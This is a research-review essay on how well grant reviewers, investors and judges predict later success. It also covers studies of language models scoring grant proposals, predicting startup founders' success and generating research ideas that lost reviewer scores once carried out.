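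Doyle, Quinn and colleagues (2015), in *Association of percentile ranking with citation impact and productivity*, studied 1,755 new grants that the National Institute of Mental Health funded between 2000 and 2009. They found no association between a grant's score and its productivity or citation impact, whether or not they adjusted for subject, funding and the investigator. But the investigator's earlier funding and publications were moderately strong predictors of citation impact.

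This result probably isn't due to sample size. With 1,755 grants, the standard error of a correlation is about 0.024, so the study would nearly always have detected a true correlation of 0.09. The association was probably weaker at this institute than in NIH as a whole, perhaps partly because Doyle and colleagues studied only new projects. Li and Agha found that citations fell by 1.3% per point for new projects and 1.8% for renewals, where reviewers can see what the earlier grant achieved.

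The most encouraging result comes from outside NIH. In *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures*, Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues (2014) analyzed a biomedical program whose reviews AIBS managed between 1999 and 2006. The program funded 227 of 2,063 applications, and the funder was willing to accept worse scores than NIH was. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, a later paper on the same grants, reports a median of 10 reviewers. Gallo and colleagues adjusted citations for each paper's age and reported an R² of 0.44 between scores and citations, which would imply a correlation of 0.66.

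That figure describes group averages, not individual grants. Gallo and colleagues sorted the grants into 21 groups, each with a single score, averaged the citations in each group, and fitted a line to the 21 averages. Averaging removes most of the differences between grants with the same score, and those differences make a single grant's citations hard to predict. They also excluded one heavily cited grant with an excellent score so that it would not create a false trend.

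Another of their tests allows a rough estimate for individual grants. Grants that scored 1.7 or better, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), had significantly more citations than the rest (t = 2.66, 218 degrees of freedom). This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18, or about 0.22 after allowing for the information lost by splitting the scores into two groups. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 227 grants, but it is around twice the NIH figure. One reason may be the wider range of scores. Another, suggested by Gallo and colleagues, is that this program reviewed every application as new. At NIH, applicants could revise and resubmit, and a score may have improved because they had answered the reviewers' comments rather than because the idea was better.

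Citations in this program were also concentrated, with 30% of the grants accounting for 89% of the total. To predict that total, a reviewer therefore has to identify a few exceptional projects, and many of the rest will contribute little whatever their scores.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still rely on these older data. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) cites Gallo and colleagues along with a 2018 review of 105 studies, which concluded that grant peer review is at best a weak predictor of later performance. Hesselberg and colleagues quote a literature review that reached the same conclusion, and they name low agreement between reviewers as one of the main reasons. But low agreement can't be the whole explanation. If a panel's average score has a reliability of 0.5, noise reduces its correlation with results by only about 30%, so removing all the noise would raise a correlation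 of 0.09 only to 0.13.

### Following rejected applications

Lindner and Nakamura argued in 2015 that no study of this kind can establish whether NIH's peer review works. They worked for the NIH center that organizes most of the reviews, so they had an interest in the answer, but their objections are serious. The main one is that nobody sees what the rejected applications would have achieved, a problem known as range restriction.

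If citations kept falling by 2% per percentile point all the way to the 100th percentile, and citations to grants with the same score kept varying by the same proportion, the correlation across all applications would be about 0.25, compared with 0.09 among the funded ones. This rough estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. If the relationship flattens, as Li and Agha's results for the most-cited papers suggest, the true figure is lower. If many applications near the bottom have flaws that would ruin the project, it may be higher.

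NIH's institutes fund few poorly scored applications and pick them for their promise, so these grants may do better than other applications with the same scores would have. That would make reviewers seem worse at predicting results than they are. Li and Agha's data fit this explanation. Among the 1% of grants with scores worse than 50, worse scores went with more citations. Li and Agha also repeated their analysis using only applications with scores of 15 or better, where NIH funds about 93% and staff have little room to choose. Each one-point worsening in score then went with 2.9% fewer citations, compared with 1.6% in the original analysis. The difference could be because selection by staff had hidden part of the relationship, or because the relationship really is steeper among the best-scored applications.

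A more direct test came about by accident when the US Congress passed an economic stimulus act in February 2009 that gave NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years. NIH used some of the money to fund projects that had scored well in review but fallen just outside the regular budget, 3,869 of them in 2009 and another 628 in 2010. These projects would otherwise have gone unfunded, so their results show what applications just below the usual cutoff can achieve.

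Park, Lee and Kim (2014), in *Project Selection in NIH*, compared these stimulus projects with the regular projects that NIH had chosen the first time. The impact of the stimulus projects' papers was 13.8% lower per dollar, and the regular projects were 2.2 percentage points more likely to produce an article in the most-cited 5%. The stimulus projects were no more likely than the regular ones to produce nothing. The regular projects were therefore somewhat better on average, mostly because they had more major successes. This matches Li and Agha's finding that panels are better at spotting exceptional work than at avoiding failure.

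The differences almost disappeared when Park and colleagues controlled for visible features of the projects, such as the team's size, its recent grant money and its institution's record of winning grants. NIH may therefore have been choosing strong teams more than strong ideas, and that skill doesn't help when comparing plans from a single AI agent. Li and Agha's data are more reassuring, because three quarters of the association between scores and citations remained after they controlled for the investigator's record and institution.

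At the heart institute, grants that missed the normal cutoff but were funded by the stimulus had about as much citation impact per dollar as regular grants. Danthi, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Citation impact of NHLBI R01 grants*, compared 165 of these stimulus grants with 458 regular ones. The stimulus grants were smaller, with a median of $1.03 million against $1.87 million, and shorter, at 3.0 years against 4.9. Their median citation impact per million dollars was 2.15, against 2.03 for the regular grants, a difference well within chance. However, results varied so much within each group that the study could easily have missed a true difference of 14%, like the one Park and colleagues found. Conor Gowder describes a similar comparison of NIH awards to small businesses, in which stimulus-funded companies did about as well as the others, but only 19 companies were stimulus-funded.

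Even if panels sort applications well, winners and losers near the cutoff would differ little, because luck decides many of those cases. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* cites an Australian study that simulated different draws of reviewers for 2,705 applications. Of the 620 applications that had won funding, 59% lost it in some of the draws, and only 9% of all applications won funding in every draw.

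The stimulus experiment therefore covers near misses but not the bottom half of NIH's applications, which panels usually reject without discussion. Reviewers agree most about weak proposals, so their scores might predict best there, but almost no results exist for those proposals. Lindner and Nakamura describe a test that would answer the question, in which a funder chooses applications at random from the whole range of scores and has the scientists carry them out exactly as submitted. NIH has never run this test, which would require spending millions of dollars on projects that reviewers think will fail.

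### Projects that change after review

The second half of that test addresses another objection, that NIH's institutes negotiate changes, such as correcting a weak design or dropping an unnecessary experiment, before making an award. Lindner and Nakamura could not observe these changes, but they found signs of them across all 6,830 grants funded from the 2007 and 2008 applications. Awards were smaller and shorter than applicants had requested, and both cuts were larger for applications with worse scores. Decisions on these applications also took longer.

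The changes could bias the correlation in either direction. Weak plans that the institutes repair will do better than their scores predicted, which makes reviewers look less accurate than they were. But if the institutes give weak plans less money and time, those plans will do worse for reasons unrelated to their quality, and reviewers will look more accurate. Money doesn't seem to matter much, since Li and Agha's result held when they compared grants of the same size. Repairs are harder to rule out, but they should be least common among the best-scored applications. Fang and colleagues found a low correlation in a range of scores that includes many of these applications, so repairs probably aren't the main reason for it.

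### What citations measure

Lindner and Nakamura's last objection is that citations are a poor measure of scientific value. Authors tend to cite papers that help them persuade readers, and they cite striking positive results more often than equally relevant studies that found little or nothing. Some papers with more than a thousand citations have reported effects that other scientists could not reproduce. A careful experiment that shows an idea doesn't work may receive few citations, even if it is just what reviewers hoped for when they praised its design.

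If these errors are unrelated to the review scores, they make reviewers look less accurate than they are. For example, if citations correlate at only 0.5 with scientific value, the correlation of 0.09 in the NIH data would mean that scores correlate with value at 0.18.

But the errors may well be related. The people who review applications in a field are largely the people who later cite its papers, so a fashionable topic or a famous name could improve both scores and citation counts. Li and Agha tested the effect of fame and found that scores predicted citations about equally well for investigators within ten years of their last degree and for more experienced ones, but they couldn't test the effect of fashion. Their patent results are a weak check on it, because companies own most of the patents that cite NIH-funded papers and have less reason to follow academic taste. A score one standard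 deviation worse went with 14% fewer of these patents, nearly the same gap as for citations.

Citations also don't measure exactly what NIH asks reviewers to judge, which includes rigor and feasibility as well as importance. The correlation between scores and citations depends both on how well reviewers judge these qualities and on how much the qualities matter for citations, and the NIH data can't separate the two. An AI agent's experiment usually has a clearer outcome, such as the accuracy of a classifier, so testing how well graders predict that outcome would avoid much of this problem.

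### Language models as grant reviewers

Language models could make grant review cheaper, and at least one funder already uses them to reduce reviewers' work, according to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026). The study's best result came from Gemma 3 27B, a Google model that anyone can download and run. When the model read only titles and summaries, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the experts' scores, which was 56% of the correlation between the experts themselves. However, the sample was small and came from an old funding call.

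*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, 2026) tested six open-weight models on 2,267 recent applications to two UK research councils, one for the social sciences and one for engineering and the physical sciences. Gemma 3 27B again did best. Its scores correlated with individual reviewers' scores at 0.19 on average, while the reviewers' scores correlated with each other at 0.24.

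Each reviewer's score is mostly noise, so the model was closer to the reviewers' shared opinion than its correlation of 0.19 suggests. If reviewers' errors are independent, a single reviewer's score correlates with that shared opinion at √0.24 = 0.49, and the model's score correlates with it at 0.19 / 0.49 = 0.39. The model was therefore about 80% as good as one human reviewer at estimating what a large panel would think. All six models have at most 32 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of late 2026, and larger models may do better.

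Neither study compared the models' scores with what the research achieved. If a large panel's opinion correlates with citations at about 0.25, as the rough estimate for all NIH applications suggests, a model that correlates with that opinion at 0.39 would correlate with citations at only about 0.39 × 0.25 = 0.10. This assumes the model has no useful information beyond what the panel's opinion reflects. A model that used information reviewers missed could predict results better than they do, and its scores might correlate less with theirs as a result.

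## How well do investors and judges pick new ventures?

In most studies, the scores that investors and judges give new companies have a correlation between zero and 0.15 with later success, similar to the correlation for funded grants. The main exception is a Canadian program that assessed inventors' ideas.

Judging new ventures differs from judging grant proposals. The outcome is usually money or survival, which is easier to measure than the value of a scientific paper, and a few companies earn most of the money. Investors also help run the companies they choose, so their favorable opinion of a venture can itself make it more likely to succeed.

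*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examined US startups that first received venture capital between 1985 and 2009. Venture capital is money that specialist firms invest in young companies in return for part ownership. Investors lost money on about 55% of these startups. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, but they produced about half of the total gross return. The researchers had to estimate many of the final values, but this uneven pattern held under a wide range of assumptions.

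An investor who judged 94 of every 100 startups correctly but missed those six would therefore lose half the gross return. In 1999 the venture firm Sequoia Capital put $12.5 million into Google, and by 2005 its stake was worth more than $4 billion. Bessemer Ventures, another successful firm, had turned down the chance to invest.

### One venture firm's scores

Kerr and colleagues also obtained private records from a successful venture firm that had invested more than $1 billion over a decade. The firm's partners scored each company when they first invested in it. The correlation between these scores and the return multiple (the money a company returned divided by the money invested) was only 0.1. The companies that did very well had about the same spread of scores as those that failed. In a separate group of angel investors, who invest their own money, the correlation between the group's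 interest in a funded company and the company's success was below 0.1.

Both results cover only companies the investors had already chosen, so range restriction is severe. The average venture firm considers about 200 companies and invests in four. Suppose the partners had scored all 200 and funded the four with the best scores, and that scores and returns were normally distributed. A correlation of 0.1 among the funded companies would then correspond to about 0.29 among all 200. This estimate is probably too high, because partners don't choose strictly by score and returns are far from normal.

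The correlation of 0.1 is also imprecise. With 100 investments, for example, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.3 could easily produce it.

### When the grader affects the result

Venture firms give companies advice and contacts as well as money, and sometimes replace their chief executives. They also invest in stages and stop funding companies that disappoint them. If a firm gives the most help to the companies it scored highest, its early scores will look more accurate than they were.

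Kerr and colleagues compared startups that received venture capital between 1986 and 1997 with similar startups that did not. By 2007, 75% of the venture-backed companies had closed, compared with 66% of the others. But the surviving venture-backed companies employed 3.6 times as many people as all the venture-backed companies had at the start, while the survivors in the other group employed two thirds as many as that whole group had at the start. The comparison can't show how much of this difference came from investors' skill at choosing companies and how much came from their money and advice.

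Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, separated them using grants of up to $150,000 that the US Department of Energy gives small companies to test new technologies. In each competition, officials ranked about ten applicants using three outside experts' reviews of the technical approach, the ability to do the work at a reasonable cost, and the commercial impact. A separate office then decided how many of the top-ranked companies would receive a grant, usually one or two. The officials didn't know this number when they ranked the applicants, so companies just above and just below the cutoff were similar apart from the grant.

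Howell compared these companies and estimated that a grant raised a company's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10% to 19%. But among winners, and likewise among losers, companies with a better rank were not more successful. If the officials had chosen winners at random, the winners would still have attracted venture capital about twice as often as the losers, and the officials would have looked like good judges. Comparing winners' and losers' employment or revenue would be misleading for the same reason. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, estimated that the grants increased companies' employment by about 19% and their revenue by about 15%.

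The rankings may still have contained a little information. A rank among ten companies is a crude score, and the officials were also judging technical merit, which may do little to attract investors. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017), the published version of the study, concludes more cautiously that information about a company's quality "likely does not explain" the effect of winning.

### Mentors at MIT

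The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a free mentoring service for new entrepreneurs. A staff member writes a short, standardized summary of each venture and sends it to all the mentors, who are experienced entrepreneurs and executives. Each mentor then decides independently whether to offer help. A mentor's opinion of a venture has little chance to affect how it turns out, because the founders never learn how many mentors were interested and the service aims to start each venture with two to four mentors, however many volunteer.

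In *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (2015), Scott, Shu and Lubynsky followed 652 ventures that joined the service between 2005 and 2012. Each venture's summary went to an average of 144 mentors, about six of whom offered to help. By the summer of 2014, 22.4% of the ventures had regular sales. When mentors' interest was one standard deviation higher, a venture's chance of regular sales was 5.4 percentage points higher, or 3.8 points after controlling for its sector, patents, founders and contact with mentors. The result was similar among 259 ventures that had hardly met their mentors, so the mentors' help probably doesn't explain it.

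The 5.4-point difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13. Range restriction can't explain why the correlation is so low, because the service does very little screening. Chance explains only part of it. A rough calculation suggests that chance produced about 40% of the variation in interest, because just six of 144 people say yes. Removing that noise would raise the correlation to about 0.17. The mentors were also saying which ventures they wanted to work with, and they might have done better if the service had asked them to forecast sales.

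Among the roughly 120 ventures that raised money from professional investors, Scott and colleagues found no evidence that the mentors' interest predicted regular sales. This suggests that investors at the venture firm that Kerr and colleagues studied could also have some ability to sort a wider pool, despite the low correlation there. However, a correlation of 0.13 could go undetected in a sample this small.

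The published version of the study, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (2020), covers 537 ventures and 251 mentors. It reports that the mentors could identify the better ventures in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices, but not in consumer products, consumer web services or business software.

Scott and colleagues suggest that this is because a company built on a patent or a laboratory result usually ends up selling something close to its original idea. A software company can test a product cheaply and change direction, sometimes completely, so the mentors may have been judging a plan that nobody carried out. If this explanation is right, an AI agent's proposal should be easier to judge when the agent will run the experiment as written than when it will revise it along the way. But the evidence comes from comparing sectors within one program, and the sectors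 differ in many other ways.

Industry knowledge didn't seem to help. In the research-heavy sectors, interest from mentors who had mainly worked in other industries predicted sales, while interest from mentors in the venture's own industry did not. But there were nearly four times as many outsiders, so their combined opinion would have been less noisy even if each outsider was a worse judge.

### A business plan competition in Nigeria

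In 2011 a Nigerian competition called YouWiN! received 23,844 applications from people who wanted to start or expand a business. The organizers invited 6,000 applicants to a four-day course and received 4,517 full business plans, averaging 13,000 words. Twenty trained judges who knew the local business environment scored the plans out of 100 without seeing the applicants' names. The organizers gave 1,200 applicants grants averaging almost $50,000. They chose 480 winners by score and drew the other 720 at random from the remaining semi-finalists.

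McKenzie and Sansone (2019), in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, compared the scores with survival, employment, sales and profits three years later. They analyzed winners and losers separately because the grants helped companies grow. Among more than 1,050 applicants without a grant, those with higher scores did slightly worse on all four measures, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Among the winners, higher scores predicted higher employment but none of the other outcomes, and the link with employment was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for grant size.

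This was not because the plans or the results were all alike. The losers' scores ranged from 2 to 73, and some of their companies grew much larger than others. The judges also had clear instructions to pick the businesses most likely to succeed. An independent team rescored 204 of the plans, and its average was within 0.4 points of the original. The two teams were therefore about equally strict overall, but they could still have disagreed about which plans were best.

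The judges' rating of the owner's ability to manage a business was a better predictor than the total score. Among applicants without a grant, this rating predicted all four outcomes, mostly because people with higher ratings were more likely to have a business at all. The judges' overall impression of the plan predicted none of them.

McKenzie and Sansone also tried statistical models that used information about the applicants. They fitted each to 80% of the companies and tested it on the rest. Among the losers in the test group, 58.8% had a business after three years, so predicting "yes" for everyone would be right that often. The judges' scores did no better. A model that used only the Raven test, a puzzle test of abstract reasoning, was right 67.1% of the time, and so was a model that used a short list of characteristics chosen by economists. Machine learning models that could draw on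 566 pieces of information were right between 60% and 66% of the time.

Researchers gave the Raven test after the competition and assumed that people's ability had not changed, so the result is not quite a forecast. The models also had an advantage over the judges, who had no records of how earlier contestants had turned out.

Because a few companies usually matter most, McKenzie and Sansone also tested how well the judges and models could identify the top 10%. The tenth of companies that the judges scored highest included only 13% to 16% of these top companies, compared with the 10% expected from random choice. Most models identified around 20%, and the best identified about a third of the companies with the most employees. But each test group had only about 21 top companies, so the judges identified roughly three and a typical model four.

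Earlier rounds had removed many weak applicants, which may have made the rest harder to tell apart. For example, education didn't predict success, perhaps because 64% of those invited to the course had been to university, compared with 5.5% of young Nigerians. McKenzie and Sansone report that in a smaller competition in Ghana, both expert scores and survey answers helped predict growth.

### Why high accuracy can be worthless

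If success is rare, a grader can be right nearly all the time without finding any successful ventures. Suppose 1,000 startups seek money and 20 of them, or 2%, will become very successful. A grader who rejects all 1,000 is right 98% of the time but misses all 20.

A more useful grader might accept 16 of the 20 successes and 98 of the 980 failures. Only 89.8% of its judgments would be right, but 16 of the 114 companies it accepted would succeed. That is 14%, or seven times the rate from picking at random.

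The share of accepted companies that succeed is called precision, and the share of all successes that the grader accepts is called recall. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common success is in the whole pool:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

The false positive rate is the share of failing startups that the grader accepts, which is 10% here. If half of the startups succeeded, the same grader's precision would be 89% instead of 14%, with no change in skill.

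Whether a precision of 14% is good enough depends on the returns. An investor who puts the same amount into all 114 companies and loses everything on the failures breaks even if the successes return, on average, about seven times the amount invested in them. A few companies return far more than that, so an investor can be wrong about most companies and still make money.

### The Canadian inventors' program

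The Canadian Inventor's Assistance Program offered inventors an expert opinion on whether their idea would reach the market. In *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success*, Astebro and Koehler describe how an analyst rated each idea on 37 characteristics and then used judgment to combine the ratings into a forecast.

Astebro and Elhedhli (2006) built a simple model of how the analysts made their forecasts. The model counts an idea's strengths and critical flaws separately. It reproduced 91.8% of the forecasts that the analysts had got right, and it correctly predicted 86.0% of the outcomes in a later set of ideas not used to build it. Both figures measure the model's accuracy, not the analysts' own success rate.

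How impressive 86.0% accuracy is depends on what share of the ideas reached the market. If fewer than 14% did, rejecting every idea would have been more accurate. If 22.4% did, as at MIT, rejecting every idea would have been right 77.6% of the time, and the model would have been an improvement. According to Scott and colleagues, Astebro and Elhedhli also found that better evaluations were associated with higher financial returns, so the analysts' opinions contained useful information.

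The task was probably easier than choosing among startups that investors already like. One fatal flaw, such as a product that costs too much to make, can keep an idea off the market, and an analyst can often find such a flaw in a description. Predicting which of several sound ideas will earn the most is harder, because that also depends on customers, competitors and luck. Inventors' ideas that no investor has screened are also likely to contain more fatal flaws.

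A fixed list of characteristics may have helped by making analysts check the same things every time. But the Nigerian judges also used a fixed form with ten criteria, and their scores predicted almost nothing. So a checklist is not enough by itself, and the wider range of ideas and the easier question may have mattered more.

The analysts may also have influenced the results. Scott and colleagues point out that the inventors learned what the analysts thought, and an inventor who hears that an idea has a critical flaw may give up. Some negative forecasts could therefore have come true even if the idea would have sold had the inventor continued.

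### Language models as investors

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on profiles of 9,000 founders, most of whom had started US companies between 2010 and 2018. Each profile lists the founder's education, earlier jobs and any companies they had already sold, along with the new company's industry. The models had to predict which companies would raise more than $500 million, or be worth more than that when sold or listed on a stock exchange.

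In the test, 9% of the founders were successful, compared with an estimated 1.9% in reality. Rejecting every founder in the test would therefore be 91% accurate. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the best combined score for precision and recall, but it was only about 89% accurate. Of the founders it picked, 29.1% were successful (its precision), and it picked 16.2% of the successful founders (its recall).

Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o did better than leading venture firms, because its precision was 3.2 times the base rate, while the firms' real-world precision of 5.6% was 2.9 times their base rate of 1.9%. They warn that such ratios may change with the base rate. If GPT-4o kept the same recall and false positive rate at a base rate of 1.9%, its precision would be about 7.4%, still above the firms' 5.6%.

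This comparison is unfair, however, because venture firms can only invest in companies that they hear about and that accept their money. The test also leaves out moderate successes, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. For example, a company that sold for $100 million counts as neither a success nor a failure.

The models with the highest precision accepted very few founders. DeepSeek-V3's precision was 59.1%, but the detailed results imply that it chose only about 42 of the 9,000 founders, 24 of whom succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 69.1% of the successful founders by accepting about half of all founders. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

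The biggest concern is leakage, which happens when a model has already learned the outcomes from its training data. If it recognizes a famous founder, it can recall the outcome instead of predicting it. Chen and colleagues removed names, places and dates from founders' profiles, replaced universities with their rankings, and tested whether models could still identify 300 successful founders. DeepSeek-R1, working without web access, identified 17.2% of them from the original profiles and 1.3% from the anonymized ones. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could search the web, the rate fell from 77.0% to 15.1%.

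Predictions also got worse when Chen and colleagues hid these details. The recall of OpenAI's o3 model fell from 20.6% to 7.0%, and GPT-4o's precision fell from 45.8% to 29.1%. Some of the hidden details may have been legitimate clues, but Chen and colleagues suspect most of the drop came from removing leakage.

Even a little remaining leakage could matter, because the more selective models correctly picked so few successful founders. In one group of 1,500 founders, o3 correctly picked about 8. When Chen and colleagues tested whether o3 could identify 300 founders from the same group, it identified 4.3%, or about 13. They found no sign in the models' written reasoning that recognition had influenced the predictions, but that reasoning may not include everything that affects a model's answer.

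Hiding identities also can't remove hindsight. A language model trained in 2024 has training data about which industries did well in the previous decade, while an investor in 2012 had to guess. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) describes a system called Random Rule Forest, in which a language model writes yes-or-no questions about founders and answers them for each profile. People can check that the questions don't identify particular founders, but the model may still choose questions that work because its training data showed what kinds of founders succeeded.

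*CrunchLLM* (2025) adapts a language model to predict success from company data and written descriptions in Crunchbase, an online startup database. Leakage is an even greater risk with this kind of data, because companies can update their descriptions after they succeed. A fair test would need descriptions written before anyone knew the outcome and a model trained only on data from before then.

The surest way to rule out leakage and hindsight is to record a model's predictions for companies that are just starting, then wait for the results. Chen and colleagues estimate that the wait is usually 8 to 12 years for outcomes like those in VCBench.

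## Do research ideas keep their scores once they are carried out?

In the first large experiment on this question, human experts' ideas roughly kept the scores reviewers gave them in advance, while a language model's ideas lost one to two points out of ten. The experiment avoids two problems that weaken the evidence from grants and startups. The researchers carried out ideas regardless of their scores, so range restriction is much less of a concern, and the results arrived within months.

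### How the ideas got their first scores

The ideas came from an earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), for which Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 49 researchers $300 each to write a proposal about prompting. Prompting means improving a language model's answers by changing its instructions instead of retraining it. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. For each topic it drafted 4,000 short ideas, only about 200 of which were distinct, and compared them in pairs to find the best. One of the researchers also separately selected some of the agent's ideas by hand.

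A language model then rewrote all the proposals in the same style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI ideas from the human ones were right only half the time. The 79 reviewers, who didn't know who had written what, rated the ideas the agent had selected as more novel than the human ideas (5.64 against 4.84 on a scale from 1 to 10). They also expected the AI ideas to be slightly more effective (5.47 against 5.13) and slightly less feasible, but these differences could be due to chance. Their overall scores correlated strongly with novelty (0.73) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10).

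Reviewers agreed less about the ideas than reviewers usually do about finished papers. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers into two groups and checked whether both groups put the idea on the same side of the ranking. The groups agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 66% in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment and 50% by chance. The published standard deviations imply that one reviewer's forecast of effectiveness had a reliability of only about 0.1, close to Forscher and colleagues' estimate for NIH applications.

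The human ideas were probably not their writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with an idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

### Carrying out 43 ideas

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then recruited other researchers to carry out the proposals. Each researcher named some preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, without learning whether a person or the agent had written it. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Forty-three researchers finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas. They spent an average of 103 hours, and each wrote a short paper about the results. Another 58 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

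| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers scored an idea's expected effectiveness before execution and its actual effectiveness afterward. On the later review form, a 3 meant that the method did about as well as existing ones, and a 5 meant mixed results. So the typical idea wasn't a clear success, regardless of who wrote it.

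Scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on all four measures (p between 0.001 and 0.025 after correcting for multiple tests). The evidence that the human ideas ended up better is weaker. Their averages were higher on every measure after execution, but none of these differences was statistically significant when each idea counted as one data point (p = 0.18 to 0.59). When Si and colleagues instead counted each of the 181 reviews separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty. The test by idea is more trustworthy, because the four or five reviews of each project are not independent evidence about whether human ideas are better.

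The human and AI ideas seem to have been carried out about equally well. Reviewers scored the projects' faithfulness to the original proposals at 6.48 for human ideas and 6.42 for AI ideas, and gave both groups' code the same average score. The people carrying out human ideas spent more time on them, 113 hours compared with 94, which may have helped a little. Another 23 recruits dropped out, nearly all for personal reasons.

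### Did the better-scored ideas do better?

Within each group, the scores before execution said little about the scores after it. The table shows the correlations between them.

| | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ideas (19) | −0.08 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| AI ideas (24) | −0.02 | −0.32 | 0.17 | −0.09 |

These estimates are very imprecise. With 24 ideas, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.17 runs from about −0.25 to 0.54, so reviewers' forecasts could have had no predictive value or been more predictive than any seen in grant review. The negative correlation for excitement is also compatible with zero, so we can't conclude that exciting AI ideas tend to fail.

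Noise in the first reviews would have kept the correlations low in any case. If one reviewer's reliability was 0.1, the average of two or three reviews had a reliability of about 0.2. Even if the reviewers' shared opinion had predicted the results perfectly, the average score could have correlated with them at most at about √0.2 ≈ 0.45.

Combining the two groups makes the forecasts look worse. The AI ideas had higher effectiveness scores than the other group before they were carried out and lower scores afterward, which offsets the weak positive correlations within the groups. Assuming a typical spread of scores, the correlation across all 43 ideas can be roughly estimated at about zero.

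### Why the AI ideas lost more

Reviewers of a proposal often assumed that the method would work. One reviewer of an AI idea called Conceptual Pivot Prompting wrote that it would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but admitted that this was "pretty hard to predict". After execution, reviewers could see the results, and one gave another AI idea, Empathetic Cascading Networks, a low overall score because it did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy.

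Reviewers also saw flaws in the plans more easily once the projects were finished. They criticized missing comparisons with existing methods (baselines), thin analysis and heavy computing requirements, which they had rarely mentioned when judging the proposals.

These oversights could have inflated the scores of human ideas too. They helped the AI ideas more, probably because those ideas had more flaws to overlook. In the earlier study, reviewers who found problems with the agent's proposals often said that they were vague about implementation, used unsuitable datasets or made unrealistic assumptions. One AI proposal planned to use a dataset that doesn't exist. Reviewers described the human proposals as less original but better grounded in existing research and practical limits.

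Some AI ideas also gained credit for work that nobody did. Six of the 24 called for people to evaluate the models' answers, but the researchers carrying them out used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed this change. The AI idea Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting, for example, called for recruiting native speakers and cultural experts. A reviewer of the proposal thought their analysis could be a major contribution, and a reviewer of the finished paper criticized its absence. But the switch to automatic scoring explains little of the overall difference. When Si and colleagues left out all six ideas, the AI ideas' effectiveness scores still fell about 1.9 points more than the human ideas' scores.

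### An error that depends on the author

After execution, the AI ideas' effectiveness scores fell 1.83 points more than the human ideas' scores. If the reviewers' errors had been random, the average change should have been similar in both groups. The first reviews were therefore biased in a way that depended on who wrote the plan, and averaging more reviews would not have removed that bias.

Part of the 1.83 points may be luck. The 24 AI ideas that researchers carried out had an average forecast of 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the earlier study. The 19 human ideas averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all 49. Even without bias, ideas that get a lucky score the first time tend to score lower the second time, and unlucky ones tend to score higher. If both differences were luck, they would explain about 0.8 of the 1.83 points. A rough calculation suggests that the remaining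 point would be borderline statistically significant. The extra loss in excitement would still be clear.

Selection may also have contributed. The agent's proposals were the top-ranked ideas from a large pool, while each human expert submitted a single idea. Choosing the best-looking of 200 ideas tends to favor those that look better than they are. The agent's ranking method was chosen because it could tell accepted conference papers from rejected ones 71.4% of the time, so it selected for what reviewers like. But it matched the reviewers' verdicts on the study's own ideas only 53.3% of the time, which suggests that selection had little effect on those ideas' scores. If selection did matter, human ideas chosen in the same way would also have lost points.

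The reviewers didn't know who the authors were, so their bias toward the AI proposals must have come from the content. Hiding the author's name therefore doesn't remove it. Hiding the author from a language model is also difficult. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the best models recognize AI-written prose about as well as specialized detectors do, and that rewriting a person's text with AI only partly protects the author's anonymity.

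A bias toward AI ideas would matter if the company that wants a better image classifier compared its agent's proposals with its engineers' proposals, or compared two agents. It could also distort the choice among one agent's proposals, because some will have more of the features that impress reviewers. For example, a proposal that includes a large human evaluation may score higher than an equally good one that doesn't, even if the company would never pay for the evaluation.

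### The penalty for novelty

Grant reviewers may make the opposite mistake and underrate new ideas. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) ran a grant competition at a US medical school for research on hormone-related diseases. Each of 142 faculty members scored 15 randomly assigned short proposals, out of 150, for likely impact on a scale of 1 to 10, without knowing the applicants' names. To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and the researchers calculated the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the published literature.

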